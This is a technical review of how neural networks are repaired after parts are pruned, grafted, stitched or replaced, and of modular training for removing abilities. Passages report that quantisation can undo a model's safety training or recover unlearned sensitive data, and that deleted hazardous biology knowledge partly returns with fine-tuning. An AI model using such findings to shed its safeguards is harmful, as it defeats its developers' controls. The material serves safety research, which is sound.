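Most layers in a transformer increase the magnitude of the residual stream, so removing a whole layer usually leaves the stream smaller. Later layers still add outputs of roughly the usual size, so their contributions count for too much. In *PRUNE & COMP*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) correct this with a single scale factor, α. For each position in the vector, they divide the average absolute value after the removed layer by the average before it, then average these ratios to get α.

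For example, if a layer turns (10, 10) into (12, 14), the ratios are 1.2 and 1.4, so α is 1.3. Without the layer, the vector stays at (10, 10), which gives a squared error of 4 + 16 = 20. Scaling it to (13, 13) reduces the error to 1 + 1 = 2. The remaining error is in the vector's direction, which no single scale factor can correct.

Chen and colleagues make the correction by multiplying the token vectors and the output weights of all earlier layers by α, which adds no computation when the model runs. Each layer normalises its input, so those layers work as before, but the stream that leaves them is α times larger.

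The table shows the average perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B on three collections of text. The unpruned model scores 8.5.

| Rule for choosing layers | 5 removed | 5 removed, with Prune&Comp | 7 removed | 7 removed, with Prune&Comp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rise in perplexity | 15.5 | 13.0 | 18.2 | 16.2 |
| Input and output of a layer most alike | 28.7 | 14.6 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| Input and output of a run of layers most alike | 27.6 | 19.0 | 2,839 | 231 |
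| Smallest estimated effect on the loss | 513 | 16.3 | 2,840 | 25.2 |

Prune&Comp improved every result, but the scale factor was not the only cause. The method also compensates after removing each layer, before choosing the next, so it may remove different layers. This probably explains much of the largest improvements. In some cases, the choice of layers matters more than compensation. With seven layers removed, the perplexity rule gave a perplexity of 18.2 without compensation, while the rule in the second row gave 27.2 with it. That comparison favours the perplexity rule because the results are also measured by perplexity.

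More elaborate corrections don't always add much. *PCC* (2026) corrects only 0.5 per cent of the positions in the vector. Layer pruning raised LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity from 6.13 to 57.77. Scaling those positions reduced it to 33.53, and a trained linear correction reduced it to 27.74. Chen and colleagues started from 57.76 on WikiText-2, apparently after the same pruning, and reached 28.43 without training. All three results are still more than four times the original perplexity.

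Another simple correction is to adjust the bias so that the next output keeps the same average. If a removed neuron had an average output of 3 and the next matrix multiplied it by 0.5, the next output falls by 1.5 on average. Adding 1.5 to the bias makes up for this, but the neuron's variation around its own average is still lost. In the earlier example with x₁ and x₂, this correction would do nothing, because both inputs already average zero.

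When Behera and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the neurons in OPT-2.7B's MLP layers, perplexity was 2,082 without the bias correction and 18.98 with it. Neurons in OPT models never output negative numbers, so removing many of them can consistently shift a layer's average output, and the error then affects every later layer. The benefit may be smaller in models whose neurons can also output negative numbers. Young similarly uses the average input to each layer to offset the average shift that rounding causes.

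*Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) rescales the rows and columns of a pruned matrix to restore the overall strength it has lost. This correction lowered perplexity further when applied after pruning with a Wanda-based rule. It relies mainly on the weights themselves, so it remained stable with very few calibration texts.

### Refitting can reveal redundancy

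Whether a part seems redundant depends on whether the remaining weights can be adjusted after it is removed. Suppose two neurons always produce the same output, and the next layer gives each a weight of 0.5. Removing either one halves their joint contribution, so each seems necessary. But doubling the remaining neuron's weight to 1 restores the original contribution exactly, so the network only needed one of them.

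In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (August 2026), Matveev, Esser and colleagues trained small networks with between 3 and 20 hidden neurons to imitate a fixed network with 10, so any neurons beyond 10 should be largely unnecessary. They then removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, until the error reached a set limit. When they didn't adjust the remaining weights to compensate, the number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow with the network's size before pruning, as if the extra neurons were needed.

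The test was repeated with the output layer refitted after each removal, using least squares to find the best output weights for the surviving neurons. The number of parameters that had to be kept now stopped growing once the network had more neurons than the one it imitated. Some of the apparent lack of redundancy had therefore come from not adjusting the remaining weights.

Matveev and colleagues found that refitting didn't have this effect when they deleted individual weights instead of neurons, and every pruning method still kept more parameters than their geometric estimate of the number needed. They did not repeat the refitting on their other task, recognising handwritten digits, because the least-squares solution does not apply to its training objective. The output layer also holds about half the weights in these networks, so refitting it changes a large part of the network. In a language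 model, where most weights are in earlier layers, refitting only the last layer might recover much less.

### Rare behaviours, facts and safety

A compensating update minimises the average error over the calibration data, so it does little to protect rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one text in 1,000, the chance that 128 randomly chosen texts contain no example of it is 0.999¹²⁸, or about 88 per cent. If none does, the update can change the weights behind that behaviour in any way that reduces the error on those texts. Even if one text does contain it, the other 127 have far more influence on the result.

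Direct tests show that compressed models can lose facts and safety training while their usual scores look acceptable. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 compression methods on three models, including GPTQ and SparseGPT, which adjust the remaining weights to compensate, and Wanda, which doesn't. The models often remained confident when they got questions wrong that they had answered correctly before compression. A system that sends answers for human review only when confidence is low would miss many of these errors. Overall scores for social bias could also stay stable while bias rose for some groups and fell for others. Compensation did not prevent collapse under heavy compression. Llama-3.1-8B failed when either SparseGPT or Wanda removed 70 per cent of its weights.

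Studies disagree about which facts disappear first. Wu and colleagues found that mild compression preserved well-known and obscure facts about equally, but that stronger compression often reduced accuracy proportionally more on well-known ones. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found the opposite when the numbers passing through a network were rounded to 4 bits. Each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained 44 to 58, and the losses were much more common for facts that few other models knew.

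The two papers define rarity differently, study different kinds of compression and count losses differently. Suppose a model knows 10 of 100 obscure facts, loses 5 of them and guesses 2 others correctly. Its retained accuracy would be 70 per cent by Wu and colleagues' measure, although it had lost half of what it knew. Lucky guesses have less effect on the figure for well-known facts, because the model starts with more correct answers.

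*On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested GPTQ on a biomedical model after half of its experts, the sub-networks that a router selects for each token, had been removed. The model generally stayed factually consistent on biomedical tests, but its hallucination rate on general text rose from 0.031 to 0.078. GPTQ's compensating update did not prevent this increase, though the model might have done even worse with plain rounding.

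*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites Kharinaev and colleagues, who found that quantisation could remove a model's safeguards while its perplexity stayed low. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which quantised models recovered up to 83 per cent of the sensitive information that earlier training had made them forget. One possible reason is that this training had changed many weights by less than a rounding step, so rounding undid the changes.

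An update that matches layer outputs cannot distinguish an error that changes a refusal from one that changes a harmless word. The 2025 paper therefore adds a term for safety behaviour to the objective that quantisation minimises. It is still hard to tell from these results whether ordinary compensation makes safety better or worse. Comparing SparseGPT with Wanda comes close to a test, but the two methods also delete different weights. A cleaner experiment would delete the same weights from two copies of a network, apply the compensating update to only one, and compare refusals and recall of rare facts in both.

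## What does it take to replace a whole component?

A new component has to produce outputs that the rest of the network can use, and one with random weights doesn't. A developer can train the new component to copy the old one, phase it in gradually, or reuse a trained part from another network. The same problem arises in systems of several models, where replacing one model with a better one can make the whole system worse.

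### Grafting

Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*, replace components in two stages. In the first, they record what enters and leaves the old component and train the new one to reproduce it:

loss = average distance between the new component's output and the old one's

The second stage is to insert the new component and briefly train the whole network on a small part of its original training data. This stage is necessary because each new component is a slightly inaccurate copy of the one it replaces. When several components have been replaced, the later ones receive inputs that the earlier ones have distorted, so the errors add up.

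The grafting experiments used DiT-XL/2, a 28-layer transformer that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their measure of image quality was FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and the original model scores 2.27.

As a control, they first replaced components with new ones of the same design but with random weights. Any loss of quality then came from the replacement procedure, not from a worse design. With untrained attention in five layers, FID rose to 76. The first stage alone brought it down to 2.51. Replacing attention in all 28 layers was much harder:

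| Attention in all 28 layers | FID |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.27 |
| New, with random weights | 289 |
| New, after the first stage | 16.8 |
| New, after further training on 0.63% of the data | 11.3 |
| New, after further training on 5% of the data | 2.70 |
| New, after further training on 10% of the data | 2.49 |

In a separate test, all 28 MLP layers recovered to 2.54 with 10 per cent of the data.

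The distance measure used in the first stage also matters. Some outputs are far larger than the rest, especially in deep layers, and squared error gives these the most weight. Attention layers did best with absolute error, while MLP layers did best with squared error (2.33, against 2.83 with absolute error). Chandrasegaran and colleagues suggest that MLP layers are less affected by extreme values because they have twice as many parameters.

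They then used grafting to test designs that need less computation. Replacing attention in every layer with a version that uses only nearby positions raised FID to 53.9, because some layers need information from further away. Several designs that changed only some of the layers reached an FID between 2.38 and 2.64, using less than 2 per cent of the computation of the original training. In PixArt-Σ, a model that generates large images from text, grafting made generation 1.43 times as fast, but the score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, fell from 49.75 to 47.78.

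These results show that a grafted network can be about as good as the original on average, but not that it behaves the same way. FID compares the statistics of 50,000 images, so a grafted model could score well even if every image differed from the one the original would have made. The second stage also changes weights throughout the network, and it trains the model to fit the data rather than to match the original's outputs.

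### Phasing in the new component

Another approach keeps the old component in place while the new one learns. At each training step, BERT-of-Theseus (Xu et al., 2020) uses the new component with probability p and the old one otherwise, and it raises p until only the new one remains.

In *Deterministic Continuous Replacement* (2025), Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues run both components at every step and blend their outputs:

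new stream = old stream + α × old component's output + (1 − α) × new component's output

The weight α starts at 1 and falls to 0. In the experiments, it reached 0.3 after 10 per cent of training and 0 after 20 per cent, so the new component worked alone for the remaining 80 per cent.

Their argument for blending concerns the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes each weight. Suppose the gradient for some weight in the new component is a whenever that component is in use. Under random switching, it is a with probability p and zero otherwise. The average is p × a, and the switching alone adds a variance of

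p × (1 − p) × a²

If a is 4 and p is 0.5, the gradient is either 0 or 4, with an average of 2 and a variance of 4. A blend with equal weights gives a constant gradient of 2. The training examples still add noise under both methods. The comparison is slightly idealised because the later layers receive different inputs in the two cases, so a will differ. Bradbury and colleagues describe their theory as local and conditional, and it assumes the later layers stay fixed.

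Blending requires computing the outputs of both the old and new components, so the developer can penalize the difference between them with almost no extra computation. This penalty trains the new component to imitate the old one while it takes over.

The experiment was very small. Bradbury and colleagues replaced attention in a small image classifier with randomly initialised attention of the same design, and trained the classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. It reached a given accuracy sooner with blending than with random switching, but the final accuracies were similar, at about 78 to 80 per cent. They used only one random seed and haven't yet tried a different kind of component or a language model. So far, there is evidence that blending can speed up recovery, but no evidence that it leads to a better network.

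### Using a part from another model

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. *KLAS* (2026) gives the general form for two networks f and g with frozen weights:

stitched output = late layers of g (T (early layers of f (input)))

T is a small translation layer, usually the only part that needs training. According to *BioX-Bridge* (2025), researchers including Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) and Bansal and colleagues (2021) first used stitching to compare what different networks had learned. *ReStNet* (2025) reports that early studies found two networks of the same design could work well together even if they had started from different random weights.

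A translation layer is needed because the individual numbers in a network's vectors have no fixed meaning. If a developer rotates every vector in the stream and applies the opposite rotation to the matrices that read it, the output stays the same, at least in a simple network without normalisation. Two networks can therefore hold the same information in different coordinates. A part moved from one to the other then writes its output in coordinates that the rest of the new network doesn't use. For the same reason, swapping two numbers in the earlier example changed the score but left CKA at 1.

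*BioX-Bridge* notes that a very simple translation layer is often enough when the two networks represent their inputs similarly and their vectors have matching sizes. Such a layer fails when the networks process different kinds of data. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) warns that a badly trained translation layer can disrupt any network that uses it.

T can be trained to match either the features that the second network's later layers normally receive at the join or the second network's final features. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) tried both on large vision models. Matching the final features needed no labelled data and gave better results at every join tested. Matching the features at the join produced a very close match there, but the final outputs could still differ considerably because the later layers amplified small errors.

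### Predicting whether a part will fit

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) tests whether similarity at the join predicts a successful graft. Han copied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, and disturbed some of the copies' layers to different degrees. Han then moved the disturbed layers into fresh copies of the original and counted a graft as successful if the model's perplexity less than doubled.

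Of 135 grafts, 64 per cent succeeded. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher CKA at the join 79 per cent of the time. A second measure is the gap that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. It separated successes from failures equally well, but correlated more strongly with the quality of the grafted model (−0.76, compared with 0.59 for CKA).

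Grafts with low similarity (CKA) almost always failed, but grafts near the output, such as those of layers 20 and 21, failed even when CKA was about 1. Han attributes this to late layers turning small mismatches into large changes in the output.

In another experiment, he gave some of the model's middle layers random weights, then trained the damaged model until its CKA with the original was about 0.99. Its perplexity remained 100 to 10,000 times as high as the original's. When he instead trained it to match the original's output probabilities, its perplexity came within about 1 per cent of the original's.

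This is consistent with grafting, whose first stage works well by matching internal outputs, because CKA ignores rotation while grafting matches the actual numbers. Those numbers are the right target when the later layers are already trained to use them. A close match at one layer still isn't enough, so a developer also has to test the output of the whole network.

Han's altered copies started with the same coordinates as the original, so his results may not apply to parts from separately trained models, which he leaves to future work. His threshold was also lenient, since a model with almost twice the original perplexity still counted as a success.

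### Can one switch parts without breaking a network?

In debates about AI alignment, people sometimes argue that neural networks tolerate changes far better than rockets or secure software, because one can generally swap their parts without breaking them. The argument has some merit, since switching off a single attention head often does little harm and self-repair offsets part of the loss.

The evidence suggests that a replacement can often work after the developer trains the new part, a translation layer or the whole network to make it fit. Using a part with the same design or from a related model does not guarantee success. Untrained attention of exactly the same design ruined DiT-XL/2, and more than a third of Han's grafts failed although every part came from an altered copy of the same model.

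Even that claim is about average performance, since neither FID nor perplexity would show whether rare behaviours had survived.

### When a better model makes a system worse

Many products combine several models. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes such a system as a graph, with a model at each node and an arrow wherever one model's output becomes another's input. The models pass each other text, images or measurements, so replacing one is usually easier than replacing a layer, but the rest of the system may still depend on the old model's mistakes.

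For example, suppose a car's distance estimator always reads 2 metres too far, and its route planner subtracts 2 to compensate. For an obstacle 10 metres away, the estimator reports 12 and the planner correctly uses 10. If a developer corrects the estimator, it reports 10 and the planner uses 8, so the car performs worse even though its estimator is more accurate. Retraining the planner on the new readings would solve this, because it could learn to stop subtracting 2.

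In *Fixes That Fail* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the system gets worse even after the developer retrains every model that depends on the improved one. They call this a self-defeating improvement. To explain how it can happen, they divide the error of a system in which model v feeds model w into three parts:

error above the best possible = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

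The upstream error is the error that remains even if w makes the best possible use of v's output. It rises when an improved v discards information that w needs. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs might start to represent all dogs alike, which would make it useless to a second model that identifies breeds.

The approximation error arises because w may be too simple to use the information well. If w can only separate two classes with a straight line and the true boundary is curved, more accurate inputs can make its task harder. The estimation error arises because w is trained on limited data, which may not be enough to learn the pattern in v's new outputs.

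When a final model relies on two upstream models, its accuracy also depends on how well they complement each other. Suppose 20 per cent of a company's emails are phishing attempts and another 10 per cent carry infected attachments. The first filter misses all the phishing, the second misses all the infected attachments, and neither makes any other mistake. A final model that accepts an email only if both filters pass it is always right. A developer then replaces the first filter with one that catches phishing but misses infected attachments. The first filter's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but both filters now make the same mistakes, so retraining the final model can't raise its accuracy above 90 per cent.

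Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. An upstream model estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the two images, which is larger for nearby objects. The system converts disparity into distance and passes the resulting 3D points to the detectors. The old estimator had been trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The test also measured disparity error, which averaged 1.21 for the new estimator and 1.28 for the old one.

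The table gives the average precision of two detector designs, each retrained for the estimator it was used with. Higher is better.

| Detector and task | Old estimator | New estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 30.5 | 34.2 |
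| Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The losses for cars probably come from upstream error, because the new estimator was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. These losses are only about one point, and the results have no error ranges, so they are weaker evidence than the fall of almost 7 points for pedestrians with Point-RCNN.

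The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new estimator was better, so upstream error is an unlikely explanation. But the detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose 3D points had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new estimator than with the old one. For Point-RCNN, this only restored precision to about its level with the old estimator and the full training data (34.2 against 34.4). Frustum PointNet improved from 43.0 to 46.1.

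Training all the models together could prevent some of these conflicts, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is often impractical. One company may not control all the models, some can't pass training signals back to others, and a single upstream model may serve hundreds of others with different goals.

### Systems built on language models

Evidence from systems built on language models is less direct. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies retrievers, which find documents for a language model to use in its answer. It examines which queries get worse results when a separately trained retriever replaces the old one, and cites earlier research showing that search results can improve on average while getting worse for individual queries.

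*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps, on questions that require combining facts. Over ten random seeds, Llama-3.1-8B with access to tools had an average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) of 0.233. With all five components under study, it scored 0.177. This shows that components can interfere with one another, but the experiment added components instead of replacing one with a better version.

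*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which draws on twelve months of running such systems for businesses, reports that swapping one model while keeping the others fixed greatly sped up optimisation. It also reports that measuring each model separately had failed to reveal problems in the whole system. These findings are the operators' own assessment, not the result of a controlled comparison.

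*Optimas* (2025) trains a separate score for each component that should rise only when the whole system would do better, so a developer can improve one component without running the whole system every time. This addresses the kind of mismatch between improving a part and improving the whole that hurt the car detectors, provided that the scores remain accurate as the other components change.

### Training a new model to agree with the old one

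A developer can also train an updated model to avoid negative flips, which are answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) does this for a company that has fine-tuned an adapter for a task and then moves to a newer base model. The company trains a new adapter for the new base, then trains it further with MUSCLE. For each token of the training text, if the model being trained ranks the correct token first, MUSCLE pulls its probabilities towards those the new model gave before this further training. Otherwise, MUSCLE pulls them towards those of the old model.

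The table shows some of the results as percentages. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a text, and PIQA tests common sense about physical tasks. Negative flips are given as a percentage of all test items.

| Update and test | Accuracy | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.9 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
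| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 74.8 | 79.3 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.0 | 77.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.2 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, MUSCLE cut negative flips by 40 per cent and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the new adapter combines knowledge from both models. Some of the reduction in flips may therefore come from higher accuracy rather than from closer agreement with the old model.

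MUSCLE worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model had solved only 3.4 per cent of the problems, so the new model had little to learn from it, and imitating it lowered accuracy by 3 points. The low flip rate in that row is also misleading, because the update lost 59 per cent of the few answers the old model had got right (2.01 out of 3.41), and MUSCLE barely changed that share. The experiments left out updates that change how a model splits text into tokens, and Echterhoff and colleagues warn that imitation could carry over the old model's biases.

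Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, apply a similar idea to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. They add a penalty only on examples where the new model appears to do worse than the old one:

loss = preference-training loss + γ × [1 if the old model does better, otherwise 0] × KL(old, new)

The constant γ is small, usually 0.01. With DPO, a common method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, the penalty applies when the model gives the better answer a lower probability than it did before training. In practice, the penalty then raises the probability of that answer, so the method is partly extra training on good examples.

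GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with those from before preference training. The table shows the percentage that it judged worse or better.

| Dataset | Worse, DPO | Worse, with FlipGuard | Better, DPO | Better, with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 39.9 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 32.2 | 28.3 | 50.0 | 44.1 |
| Summarization | 48.2 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 56.8 |
| CVALUES | 53.6 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 51.4 |

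FlipGuard reduced the number of worse answers on every dataset. On HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, it also seemed to reduce the share of better ones by almost 6 percentage points. But when Llama-3-70B judged the same comparison, the share of better answers rose from 46.6 to 51.6 per cent, so it is unclear whether this drop is real.

The method also protected some abilities outside the preference data. DPO on UltraFeedback reduced GSM8K accuracy from 39.9 to 5.5 per cent. With FlipGuard, accuracy fell to 24.7 per cent, still a loss of about 15 points. Applying the same constraint to every example, without checking which model did better, gave 24.0 per cent, so the selective part of FlipGuard contributed little here.

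Newer methods have similar trade-offs. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that must learn additional classes. Each new class tends to narrow the gaps between existing ones, so a small shift can turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one. The method preserves those gaps, but the classifier can then learn the new classes poorly.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model that works with images and text to decline questions it cannot answer, without changing the answers it does give. A wrong refusal can still lose a correct answer, so the method sets its threshold for refusing by measuring such losses on images held back from training. Tolerating fewer losses protects more of the old answers, but the model then answers more questions it should have declined.

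## Does building a network from modules keep changes local?

Changing one module does not affect the network's output on inputs that never reach that module, but on other inputs the change can spread through attention layers and other shared parts. Developers can build modules into a network during training, add them to a finished model, or look for them in an ordinary one. So far, the results are most convincing for modules that developers build in or add.

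### Structural and functional modularity

A network is structurally modular if its components form groups with few connections between them, and functionally modular if each group does one job. Cutting the connections between groups does not guarantee that each group will do only one job. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two unconnected groups of neurons and has to learn both French and arithmetic. Each group could learn half of each subject, and deleting one group would then damage the network's performance in both subjects.

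*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Golechha and colleagues (2025) added a training loss that discouraged clusters of components from interacting. This made the network's circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised in particular tasks.

Béna and Goodman (2025) found that modules in recurrent networks may lose their specialisation when all of them can get the same information, and regain it when access is restricted (cited in Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026, *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*). A developer who wants functional modules therefore has to influence what each group learns, as well as how the groups connect.

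### Gradient routing

Gradient routing does this by deciding which weights each training example may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Gradient Routing*. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a region of the network, such as a few neurons in every layer, and labels the training examples that concern the ability to be isolated.
2. The network processes each example as usual, and training calculates a gradient for every weight.
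3. A mask multiplies each gradient by 1 or 0. For a labelled example, the mask is 1 inside the reserved region and 0 elsewhere, so only the region learns from it.
4. After training, the developer deletes the region, and the ability should go with it.

When the labels are incomplete, gradient routing has an advantage over simply leaving the labelled examples out of the training data. Suppose the network's answer in some domain is a + b, where b comes from the reserved region. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. A labelled example raises only b, while an unlabelled one raises a and b equally. If half of the examples are labelled and each step is small, b rises twice as fast as a, so training ends with a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. Deleting b then removes two thirds of the answer, whereas a network trained only on the unlabelled examples would still learn all of it.

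Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that the reserved region develops features that also help with related, unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and other states.

Their larger experiments showed that the rest of the network could suffer. In a model with 28 million parameters, they used one region to isolate what the model learned from children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the region removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did. But performance on other stories also fell, in proportion to the amount of data they had routed to the region.

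They also routed 20 words about viruses and cells to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on biology texts related to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not local. After a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text. The lasting damage was mainly to biology, but only because further training had repaired nearly all the damage on ordinary text.

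### Better masks and larger models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by also switching off the reserved weights when the model trains on general text, so that the other weights learn to work without them.

| Training text | Reserved weights in use | Reserved weights learn | Other weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | yes | yes | no |
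| Labelled as general | no | no | yes |
| Unlabelled | yes | yes | yes |

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. After they deleted those heads and neurons, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The loss in general performance was equivalent to training with about 5 or 6 per cent less compute.

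The knowledge was also hard to restore. Bringing biology back to its normal level took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for the model trained with the stricter filter. It took only 50 steps after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors on the unwanted subject.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and then removed the models' Spanish. The training data for a model with 64 million parameters included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the removal, that model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary one trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less, although even the largest model tested was tiny. Spanish and English have few words in common, so knowledge that overlaps more with the rest of the training data, such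 as biology, might leak more.

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside every MLP layer. When the model trains on virology, the ordinary layer (the core) and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only with some probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiment. On general text, a randomly chosen module sometimes runs too, so that the core learns to work with or without it. After a single training run with four modules, a developer can switch abilities on and off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

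The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training. When only half of the data had labels, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Even 0.60 is far from zero, probably because general knowledge of language helps predict any text.

Removing an ability affected other abilities only slightly. In a test on children's stories, the ratio for general stories was 0.94 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering. GRAM needs about the same training compute as one ordinary model, while filtering requires a separate model for every combination of abilities. With both methods, removal was more complete in larger models.

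Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they measured prediction, not the ability to carry out dangerous tasks. They also don't know whether instruction training would weaken the separation.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already contain separate sub-networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, a set of experts replaces the single MLP in some or all layers. A small router gives every expert a score for each token, and only the K highest-scoring experts run:

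output = sum over the top K experts of (gate × expert's output)

The gates are weights that add up to 1. If three experts score 2, 1 and 0 and K is 2, the first two run with gates of about 0.73 and 0.27. The third doesn't run, so changing it has no effect on this token in this layer.

The experts do not necessarily specialise in subjects that people would recognise. Roland and colleagues cite Xue and colleagues (2024) as evidence that ordinary routers do not reliably separate domains. Languages may be a partial exception. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) lists the experts that each language used most. Languages with much training data, such as English, shared almost none of their top experts with languages that had little, such as Bengali.

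This separation is weaker than it sounds. English and Chinese, which both have plenty of data, also shared almost none of their top 30 experts, and two languages can have different top experts while still using many of the same experts overall. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap in individual layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B by dividing the number of experts that both languages used by the number that either used. For Bengali and English, the overlap was 0.12 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.05 in late layers. For Russian and English, it was 0.41, 0.43 and 0.17.

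The RISE method trains a small set of experts and freezes everything else, including the routers. In early and late layers, it chooses experts that the target language uses more than other languages do. In the middle layers, it chooses experts that all languages use. The table shows F1 scores on a question-answering test after training on Bengali, with 128 experts trained in Qwen3 and 16 in Phi-3.5-MoE. The averages for the other eight languages are calculated from the published scores.

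| Experts trained | Qwen3, Bengali | Qwen3, other languages | Phi-3.5, Bengali | Phi-3.5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 18.8 |
| Random | 53.5 | 35.7 | 41.9 | 20.9 |
| Most used | 52.7 | 35.8 | 49.5 | 22.3 |
| Chosen by RISE | 54.2 | 35.9 | 46.9 | 19.6 |

Training the experts chosen by RISE improved Bengali and did no harm to the other languages on average. But training randomly chosen experts did the same, so the separation between languages can't explain why the others were unharmed. Freezing most of the model may have been enough to protect them. In Phi-3.5, training the most used experts gave better results than RISE for both Bengali and the other languages.

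Updating one expert can also affect tokens that never use it, through attention and the shared residual stream. The update can change the routing too, because a router's scores depend on the vector it receives. If the two experts closest to the cutoff score 1.00 and 0.98 and only one can be selected, a shift of 0.03 in one score can swap them, even when the router's weights are frozen. Fine-tuning the routers as well can directly change which experts they select. Zheng and colleagues kept the routers frozen, so their results do not show how large that direct effect would be.

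### Moving knowledge into new experts

The versions of gradient routing above train a network from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can delete:

1. REX counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. It copies the experts with the largest difference to make the new experts, and weakens the originals.
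2. It then trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text uses and updates only the old ones.
3. During this training, additional loss terms teach the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts and to keep general text away from them.
4. The developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

Separate experts were not enough without the last step, because some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts and in shared parts that the training leaves frozen.

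In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, by 48.4 percentage points. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then compared REX with other methods after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary data. This training raised the WMDP-Bio score from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent with REX, and from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent with RMU alone. The original model scored 83.2 per cent.

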